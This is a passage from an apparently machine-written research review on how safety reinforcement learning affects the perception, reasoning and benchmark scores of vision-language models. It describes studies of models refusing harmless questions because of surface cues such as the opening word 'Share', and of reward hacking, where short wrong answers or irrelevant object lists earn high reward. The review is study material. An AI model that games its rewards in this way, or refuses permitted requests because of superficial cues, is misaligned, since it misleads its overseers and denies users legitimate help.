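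To notice that, a model has to recognize the man's role from his robe and gavel, connect "him" to the man in the picture, work out what the money might buy, and foresee the result. A geometry problem similarly requires the model to recognize the figure, connect "the angle at B" to the right corner, work out which relations hold, and use them to find the answer. If both tasks use the same abilities, practice at one should help with the other. A model that refuses because it has spotted a suspicious word gets no such practice. This could explain why cruder safety training damages general ability while training that requires reasoning does not.

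The safety results fit this argument fairly well. SIUO consists of cases like the judge, in which a harmless image and a harmless request combine into something unsafe. It is the test where reading the scene should matter most, and COSMO-RL raised the 72B model's score on it by 41.4 points, about twice the gain on MM-SafetyBench or MSSBench. (It also had the most room to rise.)

There are three reasons to doubt the stronger claim that better scene reading and safer behaviour come as a package.

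Fang and colleagues found that training for reasoning often makes models less safe. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) attributes this to reinforcement learning that prioritizes correct answers over safety. Its method, SafeThink, steers the first few steps of a model's reasoning towards safety without changing the model's weights. This makes multimodal reasoning models much harder to jailbreak and preserves their reasoning ability. If early steering is enough, the models could probably already detect the danger but tended not to act on it.

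Second, describing a scene does not always help a model respond to it safely. In *SafeCap*, asking the untrained Qwen3.5-4B to describe the image before answering lowered its average safety score from 57.00 to 50.43. Training with such descriptions made Qwen3.5-4B-Base much safer but left its vision scores about the same. If the shared-reasoning argument is right, so much practice at describing images should have improved those scores at least somewhat.

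Safety training sometimes fails to carry over even to another safety task. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares answering questions about an image with "grounding", which means locating something in it. After Qwen3-VL was trained to refuse harmful questions but not harmful grounding requests, it still located things for harmful purposes almost as often as before. Training it to refuse harmful grounding requests did carry over to questions, but also made it decline many harmless ones. If refusals came from a general understanding of the scene, training on questions should have reduced harmful grounding too.

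A model probably needs to understand a scene well to recognize subtle harms, so capability training may increase how safe it can become. This doesn't imply that safety training improves its understanding of scenes.

### Why COSMO-RL's gains cannot settle the question

Before and during their safety training, the COSMO-RL models were trained on solutions from stronger teacher models, went through a full stage of reinforcement learning on general tasks, and were then trained on additional general tasks. Any of these could have produced the gains.

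The gains appear to come from longer reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL models do not reason at length by default, but the fine-tuning stage teaches them to. Yuan and colleagues found that extra reasoning effort helps far more with science and mathematics than with visual perception. The two larger COSMO-RL models likewise gained most on competition problems and graduate-level science.

Ding and colleagues also trained a fourth model, the text-only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. According to *SafeWork-R1*, it skipped the fine-tuning stage because it had already learned from a teacher's reasoning. Its GPQA Diamond score fell by 1.0 point, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose by 9.1. This suggests that the teachers' solutions, not the reinforcement learning, produced much of the gain on GPQA Diamond. The evidence is weak, however, because the models differ in many ways and the DeepSeek model did improve on other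 hard tests, including LiveCodeBench (from 41.9 to 50.5).

The gains could even hide a safety tax, a loss of general ability caused by safety training. The 72B model's average rose by 7.7 points. If capability training alone would have raised it by 10 points, the safety training lowered it by 2.3, but if capability training alone would have raised it by 5, the safety training added 2.7. The published scores are consistent with either possibility.

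### An experiment with four arms

A developer could separate these effects by training copies of one model in different ways. There are four arms:

1. the base model;
2. the base model after reinforcement learning with capability rewards only;
3. the base model after reinforcement learning with safety rewards only;
4. the base model after reinforcement learning with both.

If the recipe includes supervised fine-tuning, it should come first, so that all four arms start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint.

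Let $Y_0$, $Y_C$, $Y_S$ and $Y_{CS}$ be the arms' scores on a general image test. Ding and colleagues measured something close to $Y_{CS} - Y_0$, which combines two effects:

$$Y_{CS} - Y_0 = (Y_C - Y_0) + (Y_{CS} - Y_C)$$

The first term is the effect of capability training, and the second is the further effect of adding safety training. The shared-reasoning argument predicts that both $Y_{CS} - Y_C$ and $Y_S - Y_0$, the effect of safety training alone, are positive. A safety tax would make both negative.

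Suppose the MathVista scores are 70 for the base model, 76 after capability training, 69 after safety training and 74 after both. Safety training then lowers the score by 1 point on its own and by 2 points when added to capability training. A paper that reported only the first and last scores would show a 4-point gain in visual mathematics alongside better safety, and readers could not see either drop.

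If better reasoning makes a model safer, the arm with only capability training should be safer than the base model. The developer should run the safety tests on every arm to check this.

Equal compute means that the three trained arms get the same number of updates and generate the same number of answers, so the arms with only one kind of reward need extra training of some kind to match the combined arm. If the capability arm trains on twice as many mathematics problems, the experiment tests whether safety prompts are a better use of compute than more mathematics. This is useful to know in practice, but a loss in the combined arm could then be due to less mathematics training.

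To isolate the effect of safety training, the capability arm should train on the same general prompts as the combined arm. It can also train on the same safety prompts, with a reward for correct format alone instead of the safety rewards. The safety arm can keep the safety rewards and get only the format reward on the general prompts. This gives every trained arm the same practice in finishing its answers and marking them clearly, which may explain some of SafeGRPO's gains. A fifth arm with only the format reward would measure the effect of that practice directly.

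One run per arm will not be enough. If MathVista scores vary between training runs as much as they did in *PRIOR*, the difference between two arms with one run each has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from training variation alone. Five runs per arm reduce this to about 0.7. That many runs would take a lot of compute for a 72B model but are feasible for a 3B or 7B one.

### Studies with some of the arms

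No published VLM study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run all four arms. Several have run one or two of the trained arms, though not always with reinforcement learning.

| Study | Capability training only | Safety training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | | |
| Rong and colleagues | | Yes | |
| *SafeCap* | | Yes | |
| Ding and colleagues | | | Yes |
| *SAVeR²* | | Yes | Yes |
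| Kang and colleagues | Yes | | Yes |

*SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make large reasoning models safer and normally mixes general reasoning problems into the training. When those problems were left out, the models' general ability was notably lower and their safety was no better. This compares $Y_S$ with $Y_{CS}$. It suggests that general data protects general ability without making the models less safe, and that reasoning about safety is a poor substitute for general data.

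Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full experiment in *Beyond Task Completion*. Working at Shanghai AI Lab, which also produced SafeWork-R1, they trained Qwen3.5-9B to operate a computer from screenshots. Their demonstrations include ordinary tasks, tasks in which the agent avoids a hazard such as a fake website and still finishes, and refusals of harmful goals.

Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary tasks alone made the agent more capable but didn't make it reliably avoid attacks. After fine-tuning on all three kinds of training data, it completed 49.72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer use, and avoided 66.30% of the attacks in OS-BLIND, where a harmless instruction leads to harm because of what is on the screen. Kang and colleagues then used GRPO with a reward for completing tasks and none for safety. Task success rose to 54.17%, and attack avoidance fell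 to 64.30%.

These results suggest that improving an agent's capability does not by itself make it safe. Telling a fake website from a real one depends heavily on reading the screen, yet practice with ordinary screens was not enough. The refusal demonstrations produced most of the improvement in attack avoidance, so the agent seems mainly to have learned when to stop. The loss of only 2 points during the final stage suggests that later capability training need not erase safety, contrary to what Ding and colleagues feared.

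Kang and colleagues include no comparison model trained on safety alone, and OSWorld measures success at computer tasks, not visual mathematics or expert knowledge. The most valuable missing comparison for those abilities would be fairly easy to add. Ding and colleagues could take their model from the end of the first reinforcement-learning stage, train it on general tasks alone for as many updates as the second stage took, and compare it with the model they released.

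## How perception and visual mathematics can get worse

Training can lower a VLM's scores on visual tests in at least four ways. The model can pay less attention to the image during long reasoning, start refusing harmless questions, or learn to earn its reward without using the image. Training on brief safety answers can also shorten the reasoning the model needs for mathematics. These problems need different remedies, and much of the evidence for them comes from reasoning training or supervised fine-tuning, not from safety RL.

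### Long reasoning and attention to the image

When a language model writes a token, its attention mechanism gives a weight to each earlier token, including the visual ones. As the answer gets longer, more of this weight goes to the model's own text. If the model then relies more on what it has written about a picture than on the picture itself, it fails to correct an early misreading or substitutes a plausible guess for an observation.

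In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning-trained VLMs with their Qwen2.5-VL base models. On five tests of perception and hallucination (describing things that are not in the image), every reasoning model did worse than its base model. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone declined less than those that had supervised fine-tuning first.

They also tested models on 1,000 questions, half on perception and half on reasoning. The two 7B models with supervised fine-tuning wrote an average of 163 and 188 tokens for the perception questions, and scored 55.7% and 59.2%. The four trained with reinforcement learning alone wrote 90 to 140 tokens and scored between 60.3% and 63.3%. This fits the idea that longer responses cause the harm, but different teams trained these models on different data.

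Liu and colleagues varied the length of one model's reasoning by computing the average difference between its internal states during long and short reasoning, then adding a multiple of that difference at every layer. Accuracy first rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer. MathVista scores peaked at longer lengths than scores on a hallucination test. Leaving the reasoning empty lowered both scores, so some reasoning helps perception, and it hurts only when it runs too long.

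*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* tests the same idea by interrupting three reasoning models at punctuation marks and asking for an immediate answer. On MMStar and HallusionBench, a test built around misleading images, accuracy ended more than 2% below its peak. For one model, Vision-R1, GPT-5 attributed 55.23% of the errors to perception and 33.05% to logic.

Stopping the model's reasoning earlier would have corrected many of the perception errors. The paper gives a figure of 32.35%, which is probably a share of all errors, because according to its introduction most perception errors were recoverable (32.35 out of 55.23 is 59%). The count is generous because an error qualifies if the model gives the right answer at any of several stopping points, and a model that switches between four options will sometimes give the right one by luck. Showing the image again at intervals raised average accuracy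 by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning.

Falling attention to the image may be mostly harmless, however. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) also found that attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined in eight models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL. When they deleted all the visual tokens partway through the answer, they could remove up to 59% of the prompt's tokens with only a very small drop in performance.

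If the models had been using the image late in their answers, the deletion should have hurt performance more. They seem to extract what they need early and carry it forward in the text and in the internal states of the text tokens. An attention curve alone is therefore poor evidence of damage, though *Remember-R1* (2026) uses one, from a single image-question pair, to illustrate "visual forgetting". The gain from showing the image again is compatible with the deletion result, because models make little use of the image late in their answers and would do slightly better if they used it more. Sammani and Deligiannis capped answers at 2,048 tokens, so the results could differ for much longer reasoning.

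None of these experiments involved safety training, but safety RL could have the same effect if it taught a model to reason at length. This may have happened with SaFeR-VLM, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Xu and colleagues found that its POPE scores were lower after training, but the scores alone don't establish whether the length of its reasoning caused the drop.

A developer can test whether reasoning lowers the trained model's POPE score by making the model answer the questions immediately. If the score returns to the base model's level, the reasoning caused the drop. Comparing the model's long answers with its short ones would be misleading, because harder questions tend to get longer answers.

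### Refusals that spread to harmless questions

Safety training can teach a model to refuse based on a feature that only happens to accompany harmful requests. In VLGuard, more than 80% of the safe questions use "what" as their question word, and only unsafe requests begin with "share". In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns from these patterns, using LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned on VLGuard and ordinary data.

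The fine-tuned model refused 4.48% of VLGuard's harmless questions. When Chen and colleagues reworded the questions to begin with "Share", as in "Share the drink type in the image", it refused 91.76%. The model without safety training refused 0.36% in both cases. Hiding the word "Share" from the fine-tuned model made it less likely to refuse, which confirms that the word itself contributes to the refusals.

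The problem barely showed in general benchmark scores. TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, fell from 58.23 to 57.80. VQAv2 fell by 0.3 points and ScienceQA by 1.2, while VizWiz rose by 2.9. One likely reason is that many benchmark questions start with "what", the word associated with answering in VLGuard. A model could therefore pass a retention test and still refuse nine out of ten harmless requests that users phrase differently.

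Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness after reinforcement learning. They tested a LLaVA model trained on SPA-VL preferences with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older method that GRPO simplifies. The model refused about 39% of harmless SPA-VL questions as written, and about 79% when they were reworded to begin with "what". This shows that safety RL can make a model refuse harmless questions because of a superficial cue. Refusing questions that begin with "what" could directly lower ordinary benchmark scores, but Chen and colleagues give no general scores for this model.

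A visual feature might work in the same way. Many jailbreaks put the harmful request in the picture, so a safety dataset may pair many images of text with refusals. A model trained on it might start refusing questions about receipts, road signs or labelled charts. In the VLGuard experiments, adding noise, blur or colour changes to the images left the refusal rate for "Share" questions at about 91%, which suggests that the cue there was in the wording. But those changes leave the content of the image intact, so they do not test whether text in the image matters.

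There is little direct evidence on reading text. Chen and colleagues found almost no change in TextVQA scores. Wen and colleagues found that DPO on harmlessness judgements lowered TextVQA scores by 5.4 points and that Pragma-VL left them unchanged, but they did not count refusals. Rong and colleagues trained SafeGRPO partly on text rendered as images, but did not test text reading separately afterwards.

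To find the cue that triggers refusals, a developer can take harmless questions that the model refuses and change one feature at a time. If changing the opening word gets the model to answer, the cue was in the wording. If erasing text from the picture gets it to answer, and the question does not depend on that text, the cue was visual.

### Rewards that a model can earn without reading the image

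Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied it in Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which they trained mainly on safety questions about images. Their simplest reward depends on whether the model answers or refuses, not on whether the answer is right.

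For a harmless question, the reward is 1.5 for an attempt and -1.5 for a refusal. Each word subtracts 0.01, and an answer of more than five words gets an extra 0.1. Suppose the model is asked to describe the bottles on a shelf. A correct description in 40 words gets $1.5 - 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.2$, and a wrong one in 10 words gets $1.5 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.5$. If every answer in a GRPO group attempts the question and none is very repetitive, their rewards differ almost entirely because of length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even this small difference gives the short, wrong answer a full-sized advantage.

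Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, judged 54.9% of the 32B model's answers worse after reinforcement learning with this reward than before it. The average drop was only 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 10, so many of these answers were just slightly worse. The rating combines correctness, use of the image, helpfulness and safety, so the drop suggests worse answers to safety questions but does not measure visual accuracy.

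Yao and colleagues came closer to measuring visual accuracy with questions about charts. They trained the 2B model with a reward for correct format alone. The reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy rose by about 10% in relative terms, while the judge's overall rating of the answers declined. This experiment shows that training effort went into something other than chart reading, but not that the model lost the ability to read charts. It also gives some support to the suspicion that better formatting explains SafeGRPO's gain on MathVista, because the accuracy gain here is similar in size to the 7% rise in the 4B SafeGRPO model's MathVista score.

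Rewarding a model for mentioning what is in the image can increase reward hacking. Yao and colleagues prepared a list of about 19 objects and attributes for each image, then added a bonus for naming them and a penalty for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. A model can earn the bonus by listing objects that have nothing to do with the question. The rate of reward hacking was 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher, depending on the model's size, than with a reward that only matched words in the reference answer. That is only 7 to 11 answers out of 320, but the rate rose at all four sizes.

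On chart questions, they used a VLM to check the answers against the image, and the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that an unreliable check does harm and a reliable one helps. That is plausible, but the two comparisons also used different tasks, and a chart question leaves less room for irrelevant objects than a safety question.

This is the most direct evidence of the four on how a safety reward can teach a model to neglect the image. Yao and colleagues ran no general benchmark, so nobody knows whether the model also neglects the image when it answers questions unrelated to safety.

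A developer would see the reward climb during training while accuracy on separate visual questions stays flat or falls. The developer can also apply the blind control to the reward by giving the model each question with an image from a different question, scoring its answers as usual, and comparing the average reward with the average when the images are correct. If the two are nearly equal, the model does not need to read the image to earn its reward.

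### Short refusals and long calculations

Hard mathematics problems often need hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, whereas a refusal needs one sentence. Training on many refusals could teach a model to end its reasoning early on other tasks too.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with text-only models. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. In one version of the training data, every example had the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other version used examples from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning about whether and how to answer.

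| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after short refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Short refusals cost 31 points on average and long safety reasoning cost 7. The losses on GPQA and MATH500 are far too large to be noise. (On AIME24, the fall is from 12 correct answers out of 30 to 4.)

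Lost reasoning length may not fully explain the decline. After training on the short refusals, the model did worse on all three tests than the ordinary model from which s1.1-32B was made, which had never been trained to reason at length. Refusals of harmless problems could have contributed, as could general damage from training on the same few words so often. Huang and colleagues do not report how long the mathematics answers were or how many were refusals.

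The two versions also differed in safety. SafeChain did less damage to reasoning but left the model giving harmful answers to 30.8% of the test requests. The safety gained for a given loss in reasoning is also erratic. Another reasoning model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Some evidence suggests that short reasoning is not to blame. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and general reasoning. Perhaps the cause is how far the training examples are from the model's usual way of writing. Huang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, since a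 related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples.

These results may only partly apply to safety RL for VLMs. The tests had no images, so they didn't measure perception. A VLM that already answers briefly has little long reasoning to lose, though a "Thinking" model has plenty. The bigger difference is the training method. Fine-tuning can teach a model a fixed sentence that it would never have written, whereas GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. Huang and colleagues say that their results might not hold for reinforcement learning.

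GRPO could still shorten reasoning gradually if the briefest refusals score best. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), also on text-only models, treats the safety tax as a problem for GRPO too. Its modified method averages 80.64% on reasoning tests, 2.57 points more than plain GRPO. This compares two trained models, so it does not show how much plain GRPO lowered the score from before safety training.

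The closest match among VLMs is the DPO experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which MathVista scores fell sharply while scores on easier tests held steady. They do not report the length of the model's mathematics answers.

If shortened reasoning is the problem, scores should fall most on multi-step tests such as MathVista and OlympiadBench and hardly at all on POPE or IconQA. If excessive reasoning is the problem, scores should fall most on POPE and IconQA and hardly at all on the multi-step tests. The developer can compare the lengths of both models' answers to the same mathematics problems, then ask the trained model to work through each step. If the longer answers restore the score, the model can still reason through the problems but no longer does so by default.

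### Telling misperception from faulty calculation

When a model answers a chart question incorrectly, a developer can usually find out whether it misread the chart or miscalculated by asking two more questions. The developer first asks only for the values in the figure, then repeats the original question with the image still present and the correct values added as text.

For example, a bar chart without printed numbers shows a shop's sales over four months: 40 in January, 55 in February, 35 in March and 70 in April. The question is by what percentage April's sales exceeded the monthly average. The average is 50, so the answer is 40%. The base model gets this right, but the safety-trained model answers 33%.

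When asked only for the values, the trained model gives 40, 55, 35 and 65. Those values average 48.75, and 65 is 33% above that. The misread April bar therefore fully explains the wrong answer. Given the correct values, the model answers 40%, so its calculation is sound.

Suppose instead that the trained model reads all four bars correctly but answers 75%, and gives the same answer after receiving the correct values. April's 70 is 75% above January's 40, so the model has made a reasoning error by comparing April with January instead of with the average.

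| Values read from the figure | Answer with correct values supplied | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Misperception |
| Right | Wrong | Faulty reasoning or calculation |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both |
| Right | Right | A value changed during the long solution, or chance |

In the last case, the developer should look for the values in the original solution. If the model wrote 65 there but says 70 when asked directly, it can read the bar but gets its value wrong while solving the problem, which would suggest the effect of long reasoning.

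Geometry needs more care, because a figure contains relations as well as numbers. For a right triangle, the supplied text should identify the right angle and the sides that have the given lengths. It should include only facts visible in the figure, and no intermediate results. Even then, the text helps somewhat with the reasoning, because it shows the model which facts matter.

Chance can also make the test look more informative than it is, because a model sometimes corrects a wrong answer just by trying again. Suppose a developer has 40 wrong answers, and supplying the values corrects 24. If repeating the original question without the values corrects 6, then the values themselves account for correcting only about 18 of the 40. The developer should also run the same steps on the base model, using the questions that it got wrong and the trained model got right, since training may have fixed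 some misreadings while causing others.

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* instead has GPT-5 read the reasoning and assign each error a category. This is quicker and requires no new answers from the model under test, but it depends on GPT-5 reading the figure correctly and can only describe the error. Supplying the values tests whether removing the misreading also removes the error.

### Why published losses are scarce

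Papers from 2026 that report losses on individual tests after safety RL of a VLM are hard to find. The clearest case is still the evaluation of SaFeR-VLM by Xu and colleagues. SafeGRPO's two declines were both under one point, and the largest loss in COSMO-RL was on text-only instruction following.

Related safety training gives similarly mild results. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL to give the right instruction priority when several conflict. The 4B model's MMMU score fell from 70.67 to 69.22 and the 8B model's from 72.89 to 72.56. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, they lost 0.1 and 0.6 points. All four scores fell, but the largest fall amounts to about 13 questions out of 900. Adding a safety prompt to the untrained 4B model cost more, at 2.0 points on MMMU. (The paper lists exactly the same two scores for the 8B model with this prompt as for the 4B model, which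 looks like a copying error.)

*ContraSafe-VL* (2026), which trains Qwen2-VL-7B on safety preferences, claims no significant degradation on three general tests. One of them, MathVision, is a set of visual mathematics problems so hard that the base model scores only 19.45, which leaves little room to measure a loss.

Safety training may do little damage when researchers do it carefully. Selective reporting is another possible explanation. A team that sees a large drop on a general test can adjust the method until the drop disappears, which is good practice, or it can leave the test out. Readers can't tell which happened, because the published table shows no large drop in either case. SaFeR-VLM's losses became known only when a later paper used it as a baseline.

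Most of the large losses in this literature come from rival methods that researchers compared with their own: VLGuard fine-tuning for Rong and colleagues, DPO for Wen and colleagues, and SaFeR-VLM for Xu and colleagues. The new methods may be better, but researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, and less reason to publish when their own fails. This doesn't prove that anyone hid a result.

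The choice of tests can hide losses unintentionally. Neither *Seeing Through Conflicts* nor *ContraSafe-VL* includes MM-Vet or MathVista in its general results, although the largest losses from SaFeR-VLM and DPO appeared on those two tests.

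## Training choices that protect general ability

GRPO reinforces answers the model has just written, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can pull the model towards text it would almost never produce. This may be why reinforcement learning often damages other abilities less than SFT does, and it suggests monitoring how far training moves the model's output distribution.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

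Suppose a model always declines to explain how to make poisonous gas, but does so in two ways. In 90% of its answers it explains the danger, and in 10% it writes one curt sentence. A safety reward gives both the same score, so GRPO has no reason to favour either, and the split might drift to 80/20. SFT on a dataset of curt refusals might move it to 1/99. The two trained models are equally safe, but their KL divergence from the base model $\pi_0$ is very different:

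$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

- After GRPO: $0.9\ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.2) \approx 0.04$.
- After SFT: $0.9\ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.99) \approx 3.82$.

The order of the two models matters. Averaging over the trained model's answers instead of the base model's would give 2.22 in the SFT case.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. They trained a text model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained many versions with different settings, to compare versions that were equally good at the new task. GRPO, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, left scores on older tasks almost unchanged. SFT versions with similar scores on the new task lost older abilities, most sharply after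 training on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues then trained a small image classifier many times to look for the cause of forgetting. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model, while the size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. To test this more directly in the classifier, they worked out which correct labels lay closest to the base model's own outputs. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training toward a target close to the base model's outputs therefore seems to protect old abilities, and reinforcement learning tends to find such a target by itself.

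In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in text models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured the average loss in performance on the others, which included mathematics and two safety tests. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge. A negative loss means that performance improved.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
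|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Their data give weaker support for the link between KL divergence and lost accuracy. Across two small models the correlation was 0.52, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in lost accuracy. GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 70.6 in Llama 3.2 1B with no loss of accuracy, whereas one form of SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of only 3.0 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and lowered accuracy by 14 points. KL divergence may still be useful for comparing checkpoints from one run, but no fixed value marks where damage begins.

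Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence for VLMs in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven image tasks in sequence, from school science to medical images, and then ran three general tests, including MMLU-Pro, a harder, text-only relative of MMLU. One of their training methods was ReMax, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each sampled answer with the model's single most predictable one.

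| Test and prompt | Base | SFT | GRPO | GRPO without KL penalty | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, reasoning | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 | 48.7 |
| MMMU, direct answer | 48.7 | 39.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 45.2 | 35.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct answer | 40.0 | 30.1 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 41.0 |
| POPE, reasoning | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 74.2 | 85.2 |
| POPE, direct answer | 82.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 87.6 | 87.2 |

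GRPO raised all six scores and SFT lowered all six. As in the SafeGRPO comparison, the learning rate for SFT was ten times the rate for GRPO, so the training method may not explain the whole difference in scores.

The three teams disagree about the cause. Lai and colleagues point out that GRPO makes no reward-driven update when all the answers to a prompt score the same, whereas SFT always pushes the model towards the reference answer. The other two teams attribute the effect to learning from the model's own answers, which they tested more directly. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a method that reinforced correct answers and ignored wrong ones behaved much like GRPO. Chen and colleagues found that REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare answers as GRPO does, also caused little forgetting.

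### When reinforcement learning still forgets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Taming the Implicit*, which trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on eight tasks in sequence. By the end, GRPO had lost an average of 5.96 points on earlier tasks, compared with 10.54 for SFT and 12.74 for ReMax, another reinforcement learning method. SFT still finished with a higher average over all the tasks, 60.13 against 54.70 for GRPO, because it had learned them better in the first place. GRPO's smaller loss was therefore partly a result of having learned the tasks less well.

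Most of GRPO's loss came with the seventh task, mathematics and logic. The loss was 1.70 points after the sixth task, reading text in images, and 5.77 after the seventh. SFT's loss rose from 9.14 to 39.38 points at the same stage, then fell to 10.54 after the eighth task, operating a graphical interface. The abilities returned so quickly that the model probably never lost them, and the mathematics training may instead have changed how it wrote its answers.

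Rewarding answers that the base model rarely gives can also move it far. If the base model earns a right-or-wrong reward with probability $p$, a lemma from Shenfeld and colleagues implies that the nearest model that always earns it is at a KL divergence of $-\ln p$, averaged over the new model's answers. If the reward is for refusing harmful requests, a model that already refuses half of them has to move by at least 0.69, and one that refuses 1% has to move by at least 4.6.

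Long training is a risk to general ability because each update starts from the current model, not the base model, so small changes can add up. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting once the target was far enough from the starting point.

Staying close to the original model on one kind of prompt does not ensure staying close on another. When Lai and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the POPE score fell by 12.4 points with reasoning prompts but rose by 5.4 with direct prompts.

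None of these four studies trained a model for safety. Their results make it plausible that models forget less after safety RL than after SFT on safety data, but SaFeR-VLM, which was trained for safety with GRPO, still lost five to ten points on average.

### Which prompts to include

Safety training needs harmful prompts to teach refusal, harmless prompts that resemble them to limit over-refusal, and ordinary tasks to maintain other abilities. The harmless prompts should vary in wording and image type so that no single word or visual feature predicts a refusal.

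The best VLM evidence on ordinary tasks comes from Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct on 1,447 safety prompts and 2,500 ordinary conversations. The base model scored 64.0 on MMStar and the trained model 62.3. When they left out the conversations, the score fell to 52.4. Including the conversations did not lower the safety results. Averaged over five groups of safety tests, 42.5% of answers were both safe and helpful with them and 41.6% without. On a LLaVA model, leaving them out lowered the average general score from 33.6 to 27.3.

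Deng and colleagues used distillation rather than GRPO, but *SAVeR²* found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues gave ordinary examples a fifth of the weight in each regular update, and a fifth of Pragma-VL's prompts were general. A fifth is a reasonable starting share, though these results don't show that it is the best.

In GRPO, ordinary questions need a reward that can detect wrong answers, and the model should sometimes get them wrong. Otherwise only the KL penalty acts on those questions, though that may still be useful. When Lai and colleagues removed prompts on which the model never succeeded, leaving between 37% and 81% of the data for each task, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Perhaps the KL penalty on those prompts had been limiting how much the model changed, or perhaps the model would have learned to solve some of them later.

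### Learning rate, number of steps and KL penalty

SafeGRPO and both continual-training studies of VLMs used a learning rate of 0.000001 for reinforcement learning. Their main comparisons don't vary it, so they don't show how much safety would be lost at a lower rate. The clearest evidence on this trade-off comes from SFT on text models in *Retaining by Doing*, where cutting the rate to a tenth reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes over the data. But the 7B and 8B text models forgot little under GRPO at 0.000005, so the usual VLM rate may be lower than necessary.

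Developers should stop safety RL soon after the model reaches the safety target. Stopping too early leaves the model unsafe, while extra steps move it further from the starting model for little benefit. Late in training, most prompts produce only safe answers and no longer contribute to the update. The update then depends on the few prompts whose answers still receive different scores, and some of those differences will be labelling or scoring mistakes.

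The KL penalty seems useful mainly for guarding against occasional failures. In text models, Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. In VLM experiments, Lai and colleagues found that removing it barely changed the average score on the trained tasks, but training became unstable in the later stages and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The fall in the POPE score is another reason to keep the penalty.

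At the usual strength, the penalty should cost little safety. For a reward $r$ and a KL coefficient $\beta$, the ideal trained model is

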